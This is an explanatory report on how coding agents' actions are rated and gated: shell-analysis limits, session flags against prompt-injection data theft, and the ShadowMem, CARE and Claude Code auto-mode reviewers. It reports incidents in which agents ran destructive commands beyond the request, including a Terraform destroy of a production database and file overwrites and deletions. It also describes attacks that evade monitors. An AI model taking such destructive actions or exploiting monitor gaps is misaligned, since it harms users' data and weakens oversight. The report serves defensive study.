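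Alan Turing proved that no program can determine for every program P whether P will eventually stop, so a perfect checker can't exist. For example, suppose P searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stops when it finds one. Nobody knows whether such a number exists, so the checker would have to solve an open problem in mathematics to classify a short script.

The theorem rules out a checker that correctly classifies every program as harmful or harmless, but it permits one that is right about most programs or sometimes answers "unknown". It also permits a cautious checker that allows a program only when it can establish that the program is harmless. The simplest cautious checker stops every program, so it misses no harmful ones but is useless. A better one might allow `ls` and a few other commands it can fully analyze, follow scripts as far as it can, and ask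 the user about the rest.

Such a checker never allows a destructive program, as long as its model of the commands is right. But it also stops some harmless programs, because it can't prove they are harmless. In project A, it would stop the tests if `check.js` contained anything it couldn't analyze. Rice's theorem implies that better engineering can reduce these false alarms but can't eliminate them for all programs.

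The theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has finite memory, so a checker could in principle go through every state the computer might reach, but there are far too many for this to be practical.

Practical analysers often give up the guarantee as well. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) surveys 246 static analysers for security and finds 99 papers that discuss their tool's limitations. Of these, 52 mention approximations, which can cause false alarms and misses, and 21 mention features that are determined only when a program runs, such as code that the program generates.

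Most failures of flag-based checkers have a more ordinary cause than Rice's theorem, though. The theorem applies even when a checker has the whole program, but a flag-based checker usually has only one line. It misses the deletion in project B because it never opens `setup.js`.

### Replacing data without deleting it

Some commands destroy data by overwriting it. For example, if `report.md` already exists, `cp draft.md report.md` replaces its contents. CARE allows this inside the project because it treats `cp` as an ordinary local change.

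The sample action `mkdir archive && mv *.log archive/` can only move the log files into a new, empty folder, because `mkdir` fails if `archive` already exists and `&&` then prevents `mv` from running. Many developers write `mkdir -p` instead, which accepts an existing folder. If that folder contains last week's `server.log`, `mv` normally replaces it with this week's without warning. CARE's published tables give both versions the same score.

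Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, in *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, describe a real bug of this kind in a script for a computing cluster. The script found a set of files and moved them one after another to a target folder. If the folder didn't exist, `mv` instead renamed each file to the folder's name, so each file replaced the one before it and only the last survived.

Synchronising two folders can do more damage. `rsync -a --delete photos/ backup/` makes the backup match the photo folder, and the `--delete` option removes anything from the backup that is no longer in the photo folder. If someone has accidentally emptied the photo folder, the next synchronisation empties the backup too. CARE puts `rsync` in its network class even when both folders are on the same machine. Unless another rule matches, the command is flagged only for network access, scores 0.12 and runs.

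Designers also disagree about whether replacement counts as destruction. Under MCP's schema, it does. A deletion rule in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) covers `rsync --delete` and `truncate -s 0`, which empties a file, but explicitly excludes overwriting a file. The rule therefore doesn't cover copying an empty file over a full one, which has the same result as `truncate -s 0`.

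The exception is understandable because a coding agent overwrites files all day, and stopping every overwrite would be impractical. But writing caused more of the file incidents described earlier than deletion did, so the exception leaves a major cause of these incidents unflagged. A checker that can read the disk could narrow the exception. If the destination file already exists and the project's version history has no copy of its current contents, the checker should flag the overwrite as it would a deletion.

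### The target, and what the shell settles at run time

Even a correctly flagged deletion may have the wrong target. One cause is a symbolic link, a name in one folder that stands for a file or folder elsewhere. If `data` is a link to a folder that a team shares, `cp sample.csv data/customers.csv` looks like a change inside the project but may replace a file the whole team uses. CARE checks where links lead, which would catch a link into a protected system folder but not one into a shared folder of ordinary files. A link can also change between the check and the execution, and Liu and colleagues leave that danger to other protections.

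The shell also adds uncertainty, because it rewrites a command's words before running it. It replaces `~` with the user's home directory, a variable with its value, an embedded command with its output, and a pattern such as `*.log` with the names of matching files. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019) describes this process, called word expansion, and warns that it can easily produce too many or too few arguments.

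Kallas, Mustafa and colleagues point out in *Practically Correct, Just-in-Time Shell Script Parallelization* that a shell command's result often depends on the current state of the shell and the file system. A checker that reads only the text therefore can't determine what `rm "$OLD"/*` will delete. Testing a script once isn't enough either. *NaSh* (2025) notes that a script's author must judge whether it will behave correctly later, when its inputs and environment may be different.

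A checker can also parse a command line differently from the shell that runs it. Its flags then describe a different command from the one the shell executes.

A bug in the Linux updater for Steam, a games platform, shows how an ordinary script can go wrong during expansion. In 2015 it deleted some users' files far outside the Steam folder. The updater was supposed to clear its own folder before installing a new version, with this line:

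`rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*`

An earlier line set `STEAMROOT` by taking the path the user had started the script with, removing the file name, and changing to the remaining folder. If the user started the script as `/opt/steam/update.sh`, this gave `/opt/steam`. If the user was already in that folder and started the script as plain `update.sh`, the path contained no folder to change to, so the attempt failed and `STEAMROOT` stayed empty. The shell then expanded the deletion to everything under `/`, and `rm` removed every file that the user had permission to delete.

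A checker that looks for text patterns can be written to warn about this line, but the warning doesn't reliably match the danger. *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* (Lazarek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) shows two attempted repairs that differ by one character. One runs the deletion only if the folder isn't `/`, and the other only if it is. ShellCheck, the most widely used pattern-based checker for shell scripts, didn't identify the first as safe or the second as certain to be disastrous.

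SaSh, the analyser that Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues built, instead works out a script's possible effects without running it. It uses symbolic execution, which means following the script with placeholders for unknown values. In the Steam script, it follows one path on which the change of folder succeeds and another on which it fails. On the failing path, it records that `STEAMROOT` is empty. When it reaches `rm`, it applies a description of the command's effects to a model of the file system and finds that the deletion would reach `/`. SaSh found the bug in the full 450-line updater in 4.8 seconds.

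Lazarek and colleagues tested SaSh on 61 real scripts with 116 documented bugs. It found 115 of them within a minute per script, while ShellCheck gave a relevant warning for 42. The researchers then rewrote the code containing those 42 bugs to look different but do the same thing. SaSh still found all 42, and ShellCheck found none. This is good evidence that analysing a script's effects works better than matching its text.

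SaSh's score of 115 out of 116 is not a detection rate for agents' actions. Not all the bugs destroy data; some are constant conditions or misused variable names. The researchers counted a false positive only if SaSh still warned about a bug after it was repaired. That never happened, but this doesn't show how often SaSh would interrupt ordinary work.

SaSh also makes optimistic assumptions, because otherwise it would warn about nearly every script. People wrote its command descriptions by hand, and it assumes that a command without one has no effect. A compiled deployment tool like the one in *Shall We Approve?* would therefore probably pass without a warning. A cautious checker would have to assume that the tool does have an effect and stop it.

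The single miss involved a script that installs a basic Debian system. When a user asked it only to print a list of required packages, it printed the list and then deleted the folder the user had named as the target. SaSh did not flag the deletion because scripts often delete a folder that a user names, and this deletion was wrong only because the user had asked for a list.

### Damage that comes later

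Some actions do no damage when they run but change what another program does later. Suppose an agent tidying a server's configuration reduces how long logs are kept from 365 days to 7. The edit changes one number in a text file. That night, a scheduled job reads the new value and deletes almost a year of logs. The agent never proposes the deletion, so its host has no chance to check it.

Infrastructure tools work this way by design. Terraform, for example, creates, changes and removes cloud resources so that they match a description in configuration files. If an agent removes the lines that describe a database, the edit itself leaves the database intact, but the next time someone applies the configuration, Terraform plans to delete the database.

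A checker could flag edits to files that control how other programs behave, but it would need a list of those files. Patchwork's "medium" rating for the project's configuration is a simple version of this. The rating doesn't separate a harmless colour scheme change from a change to the log settings, since both are edits to configuration.

The same gap appears when an agent writes a script and later runs it. The deletion rule in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* correctly does not flag writing a script or migration file that contains `rm` or `DROP`, because writing the file deletes nothing. But the command that later runs the file may show only the file's name, and then neither action is flagged.

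### Rights the agent already holds

The privilege flag doesn't cover rights that the agent already holds, and these often go far beyond what the task requires. Suppose a developer logs in to the company's cloud account, starts a coding agent in the same terminal and asks it to upload a web page. The account can also delete databases and their backups.

A request for more rights is a poor measure of harm, as SaSh's handling of `sudo` shows. SaSh describes a command the same way with or without `sudo` in front of it. The prefix can determine whether a deletion is permitted, but the deletion removes the same files either way.

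A more useful flag would record what the current session can destroy. A host could derive it from the permissions of the accounts and keys that the agent can reach. The flag would have the same value for every action in the session, so it wouldn't help to rank them, but it would indicate how much damage an unflagged destructive action could do. Seeing it might also lead the developer to start the agent with a weaker account. In the test-script example, if the account could change only the test database, a wrong value in `DATABASE_URL` would be harmless.

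### How DataTalks.Club lost its production database

*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, a post on the blog alexeyondata, is Alexey Grigorev's account of an accident he had on 26 February 2026. Grigorev, who founded the course platform DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added the new site to the Terraform setup that already managed the course platform, although the agent had advised him to keep the two separate.

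Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file. Grigorev had recently changed computers, and this file was still on the old one. When the agent ran Terraform on the new computer, Terraform found no record of existing infrastructure and began to create everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

Grigorev asked the agent to identify the duplicates and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with the old one. Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then proposed finishing the cleanup with `terraform destroy`, saying that Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. That seemed logical to Grigorev, so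 he let the agent run the command.

The command removes the resources listed in the state file. The old file listed the production system, so Terraform deleted the database, network and servers behind the course platform, including two and a half years of students' work. The automated backups disappeared along with the database.

Grigorev doesn't give the exact text of every command, but his description is enough to assign the flags and apply the crude rule:

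| Step | Destructive | Uses the network | Asks for more rights | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preview the changes with `terraform plan` | no | yes | no | medium |
| Create resources with `terraform apply` | not visible | yes | no | unknown |
| Delete duplicates with AWS's command-line tool | yes | yes | no | high |
| Unpack the archive with the old state file | not visible | no | no | unknown |
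| Run `terraform destroy` | yes | yes | no | high |

The final command, `terraform destroy`, was recognisably destructive from its name, and a host that prompts for approval of high-risk actions would have prompted for it. But the intended deletion of duplicates had the same flags and risk level, so Grigorev had no reason, based on the rating, to treat `terraform destroy` differently. He already expected a deletion, so he might well have approved the command.

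Unpacking the archive contributed to the destruction indirectly. It replaced one small file on a laptop, which changed the target of a later command from a few duplicates to the whole production system. A checker that classifies unpacking an archive as an ordinary local change, as CARE does, would have rated this step low-risk. The privilege flag would have stayed off throughout, because the agent already had the AWS access it was using.

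Fortune (2026) also traces the accident to the setup on the new laptop. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the deletion to overreliance on the agent and insufficient safeguards. Grigorev agrees that he relied on the agent too much. The entry's headline doesn't mention that the data was recovered. AWS's support staff found a backup that he couldn't see in his own account and restored it, including one table with 1,943,200 rows, about 24 hours after the deletion.

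Grigorev now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself. He also keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, and has switched on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. Someone can still switch that protection off, but while it is on, AWS blocks any command to delete the database, whatever flags the command carries.

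## Why can a chain of low-risk steps be high-risk?

In the DataTalks.Club accident, unpacking an archive did no harm by itself, but it changed what `terraform destroy` deleted later. A classifier that judges each action separately can't record such a connection, which can arise within a single line of shell or between calls made hours apart.

### Commands joined in one line

Suppose an agent wants to move a photo folder to a backup disk. It plans to copy the folder with `cp -r photos /backup/` and then delete the original with `rm -r photos`. It can join the two commands in several ways:

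| Joined with | When the deletion runs | What happens if the backup disk is full |
|---|---|---|
| `&&` (and) | Only if the copy succeeded | The photos stay where they are |
| `;` (then) | After the copy, whether or not it succeeded | Photos that weren't copied are lost |
| Two vertical bars (or) | Only if the copy failed | Photos that weren't copied are lost |
| One vertical bar (pipe) | At the same time as the copy | Photos that weren't copied are lost |

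The pipe can lose photos even if the disk has enough room, because the delete command may remove them before they are copied. People are unlikely to write the pipe on purpose, but they can easily type a semicolon instead of `&&`.

All four lines contain the same two commands, so they have the same flags. The obvious way to rate a joined line is by its riskiest part, which makes all four medium under the crude rule. CARE's score barely separates them either, because the first three operators add nothing to its total and a pipe into an ordinary program adds 0.005.

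Rating a chain at the highest risk level among its commands works when the commands are independent. For example, `ls && rm -r build` is exactly as dangerous as `rm -r build` alone. This method fails when the first command determines whether the second should run or what the second acts on.

A pipe usually passes one command's output to the next. In `grep overdue customers.csv | mail partner@example.com`, `grep` picks out the customers with overdue bills and `mail` sends the list to another company. Reading the file sets no flag, but sending mail sets the network flag, so the line is medium risk. `echo hello | mail partner@example.com` is also medium risk, although it sends only a greeting.

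The decision-table rule suggested earlier, which rates reading private data and using the network together as high risk, would catch the line that sends the customer list. But it would also stop a line that displays the customer file and then mails the greeting. To tell them apart, the checker has to follow the data from one command to the next. CARE does something similar for one especially dangerous connection, where output is passed to an interpreter that may run it.

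### Creating a folder, then moving files into it

In the sample action `mkdir archive && mv *.log archive/`, `&&` prevents the move if `mkdir` fails. Even without `&&`, `mv` can't move several files to a target that isn't a folder.

Both protections disappear if the agent creates the folder in one call and then moves each file in a call of its own. Suppose `mkdir archive` fails, the agent doesn't notice, and no file or folder named `archive` exists:

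| Next call | If the folder exists | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| `mv app.log archive` | The file moves into the folder | The file gets the new name `archive` |
| `mv db.log archive` | The file moves into the folder | It replaces the first file |
| `mv web.log archive` | The file moves into the folder | It replaces the second file |

Only the contents of `web.log` survive. This is the same bug as in the cluster script described earlier, but here a host checks each step as a separate action, and each move looks like an ordinary local change. In a shell script, `&&` runs the next command only if the previous one succeeded. When an agent makes separate calls, the planner has to do this itself by reading the result of each call before it proposes the next.

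An accident like this reportedly happened in July 2025 to Anuraag Gupta, a product manager trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal. According to a Mashable report quoted on Slashdot, Gupta asked the agent to move his coding experiments to a new folder, then couldn't find the folder. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* reports that the agent misinterpreted a failed attempt to create the folder and carried on as if the folder existed. The moves then overwrote all but one of the files.

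The loss is better supported than this explanation. Gemini's statement to Gupta that the `mkdir` command had "likely failed silently" is a guess. Gupta also cautioned that he had "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows command line and had written his analysis with the help of AI, according to a commenter quoting him in a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage.

If the destination folder is missing, a single `mv` command that names several files produces an error and deletes nothing, but the one-by-one moves in the table can delete files without an error. An anonymous commenter in the forum discussion *Another AI fail* objects that moving files to a missing folder should produce an error, but this applies only to the single command, so it doesn't refute the account. The exact mechanism remains uncertain because Gupta was using Windows, whose move commands have their own overwriting rules.

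A host could prevent the loss in the table without interpreting the agent's plan. It could record that `mkdir archive` failed and block later commands that name `archive` until it exists. It could also run every move with the `-n` option, which prevents `mv` from overwriting an existing file. The first file would still get the wrong name, but later moves would not overwrite it.

In a more recent case, a step also relied on an earlier one. Willison (2026), a blog by the software developer Simon Willison, quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files in Codex, most often when users had given the agent full access without a sandbox. The model tried to point `HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the user's home directory, to a temporary folder. It then deleted the real home directory by mistake. This mistake is easy to make when each command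 runs in a new shell, because a variable set in one command has its old value again in the next.

### Three conditions for data theft

According to Model Context Protocol's March 2026 post, an agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An attacker who controls one piece of the untrusted content, such as an email, can trick the model into reading private data and sending it out.

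Users often assemble this combination without noticing, by connecting tools from several servers to one agent. The post mentions a demonstration that combined a hostile calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer. It concludes that risk is a property of the session, not of any single server. For example, whether a tool that searches email is safe depends on which other tools the agent has.

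Suppose an agent handles a company's mail. It opens a message from a stranger, reads the salary file and then sends an email to an outside address. Under the crude rule, the first and third calls are medium risk because they use the network, and the second is low risk. A host that stops only high-risk actions would let all three run.

Suppose the host keeps two flags, one for untrusted content and one for private data. Both are off when the session starts. A call that brings in either kind of material turns on the matching flag, which stays on. Once both flags are on, the host blocks any call that can send data out.

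| Call | What it does | Untrusted content | Private data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the stranger's message | on | off | runs |
| 2 | Reads the salary file | on | on | runs |
| 3 | Sends an email to an outside address | on | on | stopped |

The first two calls could come in either order. If the agent had sent its email before reading the salary file, the email would rightly have gone through, because the agent had no salaries to leak yet. A reader of Willison's newsletter suggested a stricter rule, quoted in the post, that would never allow all three capabilities in one "tainted" run. This rule is simpler to enforce, but it can stop a harmless read at the end of a session because the agent sent an email at the start.

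The record doesn't show whether the third call contains any salaries. The agent may only be telling the stranger that the office is closed on Friday, in which case the stop is a false alarm. The rule allows such errors because the host can't determine whether the planner is following the user's instructions or the stranger's.

MCP's current hints don't separate the three capabilities. The reader's suggestion would give each one its own label. Until the protocol has such labels, a host has to write its own list of which tools read private data and which can send data out.

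The three conditions also don't cover a dishonest user. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which the user asks an agent to find a confidential strategy document, look up an outside contact and email the document to that person. The session contains no text from a stranger, so the untrusted-content flag stays off and the rule allows the email.

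### When every call succeeds but the plan fails

A chain can also do harm without an attacker or a faulty command. Trofimov and Novikov, whose census of MCP hints appeared earlier, give the example of an agent that books a trip on a budget of 1,500 euros. To save time, it books a flight for 900 euros and a hotel for 700 euros in parallel. Each price is within the budget, but the total is 1,600 euros. The agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the user loses 900 euros.

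A host that kept a running total might not have prevented this. If it checked both bookings before either had gone through, each would have seemed affordable. Even if it set aside the 900 euros for the flight before checking the hotel, it would block the hotel booking and leave the user with the flight. The agent needs both prices before it buys anything, which is possible only if the tools offer a quote or a temporary hold.

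Trofimov and Novikov analyse such cases with what they call an effect history, which separates what happened in the outside world from what the agent's software records. An attempt to pay an invoice either moves money or doesn't, but the software may record the outcome as confirmed, failed or unknown. An effect survives if no later action neutralises it. A workflow, meaning a series of calls with a common goal, ends when the software commits to the result or abandons it. The execution is safe if the surviving effects fit that ending.

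Checking each call separately is riskiest when a reply gets lost. Suppose the agent pays an invoice and gets no reply. If it tries again, it may pay twice. If it assumes the payment went through, the invoice may remain unpaid. If it requests a refund to be safe, it may get one for a payment that never happened. All three reactions are reasonable, and a checker that reads only the next call can't tell which one is right.

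Some effects can't be undone even when the software knows exactly what happened. For example, an agent sends a supplier an offer, then withdraws it after the supplier has acted on it, such as by ordering materials. The withdrawal succeeds, but it doesn't reverse what the supplier has done. The only protection is to control when the supplier can see the offer.

### What tools would have to declare

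Trofimov and Novikov list eight ways a workflow's effects can go wrong and work out what a tool would have to provide to rule out each one. They then compare these requirements with MCP's four hints.

| What goes wrong | Example | What the agent's software needs | Can MCP's hints express it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An effect happens twice | A second attempt pays the invoice again | A way for the tool to recognise a repeated request | Partly |
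| A required effect is missing | The software treats an unconfirmed payment as made | A reliable report of the outcome, and a way to complete several effects together | No |
| The software undoes something that may not have happened | It requests a refund for an unconfirmed payment | The outcome of the first call before it undoes anything | No |
| An abandoned workflow leaves something behind | The user still has the non-refundable flight | A working way to undo the effect, or to hold it back | No |
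| An effect comes too early | An offer letter goes out before a manager rejects the hire | A preview or a temporary hold | No |
| One effect depends on another that is later cancelled | Invitations name a room whose reservation falls through | A record of which effects depend on which | No |
| Two effects conflict | Two coding agents publish incompatible versions of one file | Coordination over the shared file | No |
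| An outsider reacts to an effect that is later undone | A supplier acts on a withdrawn offer | Control over who can see the effect, and when | No |

The `idempotentHint` flag indicates that repeating a call is safe, but it doesn't provide a key that would let the tool recognise the repeat. Since November 2025, MCP has also had an experimental feature called tasks, which gives the software a reference number for checking on a call later. This helps when a call's outcome is unknown, unless the connection fails before the number arrives.

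These requirements depend on five properties of a call: whether repeating it changes anything, whether a later call can undo it, when its effect becomes visible, whether it always gives the same result, and whether its order relative to other calls matters. One scale from harmless to dangerous can't represent all five. For example, adding 1 to a counter can happen in any order relative to other additions, but repeating it changes the total. A file can safely be deleted twice, but it matters whether the deletion comes before or after someone reads the file.

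Whether the order of two calls matters also depends on both calls, so a flag on a single tool cannot record it. Adding more single-tool hints would not solve this. A protocol could fairly easily add a hint for undoing an action, but handling conflicts between calls requires a rule attached to the file or account they share.

The model classifies failures but doesn't measure how common they are. Trofimov and Novikov leave formal proofs for later work and exclude security violations, planning mistakes and false declarations. They also compare six existing systems for running agents more safely, none of which covers all eight failures or controls how outsiders react.

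### A model that keeps notes on the session

The two session flags above are easy to audit but record very little. Wang and colleagues' system, ShadowMem, keeps written notes instead. It is named after the shadow stack, a protected copy of the addresses a program needs to return to, which the computer uses to detect tampering with the originals.

ShadowMem uses the same small language model, Qwen3-4B, as both a memory manager and a judge. Each time the agent proposes an action, the memory manager updates the notes with anything relevant to security from the previous step. The judge then reads the notes and the proposed action, and approves or rejects the action. If it rejects the action, the run ends and a person receives the reason.

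In the strategy-document session, the notes first record that the file is confidential, then that the contact works for a possible competitor. The judge approves both searches. When the agent proposes to send the document, the judge can see both facts and rejects the call.

The judge could reread the whole history for each new action, but the total amount of reading would then grow with the square of the number of steps. If it read notes of limited length instead, the total would grow only in proportion to the number of steps.

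Wang and colleagues trained the judge and the memory manager by trial and error. They rewarded the judge for each correct decision. They rewarded the memory manager for correct decisions at the current step and, to a lesser degree, at later steps, so that it would learn to keep facts that might matter only later.

In the first test, the attacker was a user who spread a harmful task over several harmless-looking requests. The agent used GPT-5.1.

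| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | 100% |
| Judge reads the raw history, untrained | 62.5% | 79.2% |
| Judge reads the raw history, trained | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Notes and judge, both untrained | 0% | 0% |
| Notes and judge, only the judge trained | 12.5% | 88.9% |
| Notes and judge, both trained | 8.3% | 94.4% |

The full version did better on both measures than a trained judge with the raw history, and it used about half as many extra tokens (units of text that a model processes), at 7,000 per task against 12,900. Deciding what to remember is apparently a large part of the problem. The sample is small, though. The last row's figure for harmless tasks is consistent with 17 completed out of 18, so the false-alarm rate is based on a single task, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 26%.

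Carrying suspicions from one step to the next can make the judge block harmless tasks. With notes from the untrained memory manager, it stopped every one, even when the larger GPT-5-mini replaced Qwen. This may be because the memory manager is instructed to look for signs of attack, and nearly any session contains something that resembles one. With the trained version, completion of harmless tasks fell to 83.3% when the notes left out the user's intention, so useful notes also need reasons to allow an action.

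A second test used simulated banking and office-chat tasks, with instructions planted in the material that the agents read. The most persistent attack succeeded 93% to 98% of the time against three unprotected agents, and never when ShadowMem was on. With ShadowMem, the share of harmless tasks completed fell by 2.7 percentage points for two of the agents and stayed the same for the third. These are good results, but Wang and colleagues chose agents built on older models that are easy to mislead.

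Wang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how the system worked. When these attackers could read the notes and the judge's reasons and had help from a strong model, 25% of their attacks in the first test succeeded. The successful attacks used false explanations that nothing in the session could contradict. The notes can preserve what the agent has seen, but the judge can't use them to verify what a user says about the outside world.

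Another option is to compare the session with a fixed list of dangerous sequences. Wang and colleagues report that the runtime checker *AgentTrust* does this with seven attack chains. A person can read and correct such a list, which is harder with a trained model, but the list won't contain a sequence that nobody thought of.

### Flags that stay on

A flag that turns on and never turns off restricts more sessions the longer they last. Suppose 2% of an agent's calls bring in untrusted content and another 2% bring in private data. If the calls are independent, the share of sessions with both flags on after n calls is roughly:

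**(1 − 0.98ⁿ)²**

| Calls so far | Sessions with both flags on |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3% |
| 50 | 40% |
| 100 | 75% |
| 300 | more than 99% |

From then on, the host stops every call that can send data out. The 2% is only an illustration. A coding agent may have both flags on within the first few minutes if the host treats the company's source code as private and a downloaded package's documentation as untrusted. Every upload then needs approval, and so does every web search, because a search also sends text to another machine. The record no longer helps the user tell a dangerous upload from an ordinary one.

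ShadowMem can be more selective, since the judge may treat an old warning as irrelevant to the current action. But its tests don't show how well it would work over a long working day. The attacks in the first test took 3.4 turns on average and at most 24, and the tasks in the second test involved up to 18 tool calls.

Errors also add up over a session. If a check wrongly stops 1% of harmless actions and each stop ends the run, about 96% of four-step tasks will finish, but only about 37% of hundred-step tasks will. This assumes the errors are independent. A mistaken note that stays in the record could make things worse by affecting every later decision.

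Turning a flag off after a fixed number of calls would reduce the false alarms, but it would be hard to justify because the stranger's message is still in the conversation and can still influence the planner. Deleting the message isn't always enough, because the agent may have copied parts of it into a file or a summary. The safest time to clear the flags is at the start of a new session that contains none of the old material.

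Hosts can also make the flags turn on less often. An agent that needs the web for one question can send a second agent with no access to private files and accept only a short answer in a fixed format, such as a date or a price. The main session then never contains the web page's text, although the answer may still be wrong. A host can also exempt transfers to approved destinations, such as the company's own test server. In the sample action that copies a build to a server, the host would ask only if `server` wasn't an approved destination.

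The host can be more precise by attaching flags to pieces of data instead of the whole session. It could then allow an email that contains only the office's opening hours, even if the agent had read the salary file earlier. This works when ordinary code moves the data, because the host can follow each value. It is much harder when a language model writes the email after reading both the salary file and the opening hours, since any sentence might depend on anything in the conversation. A cautious host would have to give the email every flag the conversation had collected, and could again block an email that contains only the opening hours.

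## Do a second reviewer, a sandbox or a trial run make up for the errors?

A host can supplement a classifier's result by asking a language model or a person for a second opinion, limiting what any action can reach, or trying the action on a copy of the files first.

A second reviewer that receives only the actions the classifier stopped can release false alarms, but every mistaken release adds a miss. It can reduce the miss rate only if it also examines actions the classifier would have allowed.

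### CARE's model reviewer

CARE sends only doubtful commands to its reviewer. In the main test, the reviewer was Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open language model, which received the 23 commands left over after the veto rules. It was given the evidence behind each command's score and told to block the command if unsure.

It released three commands, all harmless copies from one machine to another. Liu and colleagues report that this halved the false-positive rate from 1.82% to 0.91% and left the detection rate at 75.91%. The 53 dangerous commands that CARE had missed scored too low to reach the model. If 1% of commands were dangerous, the change would raise precision from about 30% to about 46%.

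Three commands are weak evidence, though. If the reviewer's changes were as likely to be wrong as right, three changes would all be right or all be wrong one time in four (p = 0.25). The tests on harmless tasks support the result better. On the 300 single-step tasks, the reviewer reduced stops from 7 to 1. When the agent had five turns per task, stops fell from 16 to 4, and the agent solved as many tasks as it did without a guard.

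The reviewer did harm in the earlier test with 600 commands that a model had written. (The counts are arithmetic on the published percentages.)

| Guard | Commands stopped | Commands that ran successfully |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 449 (74.83%) |
| Static rules | 324 (54.00%) | 224 (37.33%) |
| Static rules and reviewer | 232 (38.67%) | 315 (52.50%) |

The reviewer released 92 commands, and 91 more commands ran successfully as a result. The result was poor partly because every command in this test came from a harmful prompt, so there were no false alarms to correct and any release could only make the figure worse. In the main test, 60% of the commands were harmless, and all the commands the reviewer released happened to be harmless.

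That doesn't explain why the reviewer released so many commands in the second test. Liu and colleagues suspect that it treated the commands as natural because the same model had written them, but they haven't tested a reviewer from another model family. The reviewer also didn't receive the harmful prompts, and without them a file transfer for theft can look the same as one for backup. Some of the releases may have been right, because a command can run successfully without doing damage.

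When the same model replaced the static rules and judged all 549 commands in the main test, it did worse than the rules on both measures, detecting 67.27% of the dangerous commands and stopping 11.25% of the harmless ones. Liu and colleagues recommend the reviewer where false alarms are the main problem and the static rules alone where missed attacks are.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic, which develops Claude Code, gives its reviewer more information. In Claude Code's auto mode, fixed rules settle the easy cases first. The user's rules can allow an action, forbid it or require Claude Code to ask first. Reading files and making routine edits inside the project need no review. A second model reviews nearly everything else.

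According to Anthropic's documentation, this reviewer receives the user's messages (CARE's doesn't), the project's instruction file and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool output. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the reasons: the agent could talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and an attacker's instructions usually arrive in tool output. As a result, the reviewer can't always check the target of an action. For example, if the agent cancels a job called abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that name in a search or made it up.

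Some of the reviewer's rules address gaps described earlier. It blocks a recursive forced deletion if the target is a variable whose value doesn't appear in the conversation. Claude Code checks for unsaved project changes before a command that would discard them, and reports the result to the reviewer. The default rules also block `terraform destroy` unless the user has clearly approved it, and a user who approves a dangerous action has to name what makes it dangerous. In the DataTalks.Club accident, Grigorev had asked only for duplicates to be deleted, so a reviewer that followed these rules should have stopped the final command. He could still have approved it after the agent gave its reason for running it.

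After a stop, the session continues. The agent receives the reason and tries another approach, so a false alarm leads to a retry rather than the loss of the whole task. After three stops in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The reviewer works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If the answer is to block, it examines the action again and reasons step by step. Anthropic published error rates for both stages:

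| Sample | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls from employees' sessions | Wrongly stopped | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Like CARE's reviewer, the second stage is limited to what the first stage stopped. It removed about 95% of the false alarms but also about 11% of the correct stops in the sample of 52.

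In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the reviewer's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

The 17% is a rough estimate. If it represents 9 misses out of 52, the 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out actions that nobody noticed, because it includes only those that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards.

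### The same reviewer on ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much higher miss rate in an independent test, reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude Code 128 deliberately vague requests to delete old code branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files, and put forbidden targets next to permitted ones. For example, a user might write that "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention" when the same list contains jobs for other tickets.

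The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 affected at least one target outside the request, and auto mode allowed 115 of them, a miss rate of 81.0%. It also stopped 22 of the 111 permitted actions, or 19.8%. Fixed rules let some of the 253 actions through without review. Among the 160 actions that the reviewer judged, it allowed 70.3% of those that affected a target outside the request and stopped 31.9% of the permitted ones.

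The 17% and the 81% come from different kinds of cases:

| | Anthropic's 52 actions | Ji and colleagues' 142 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Real work by employees | Requests written to be ambiguous |
| What makes an action dangerous | An employee refused it, or someone flagged it later | It affects something outside an exact list of permitted targets |
| Wrong targets | Whatever happened to be there | Deliberately similar to the right ones |
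| Who applied the label | People who knew the session | A language model that had the list |

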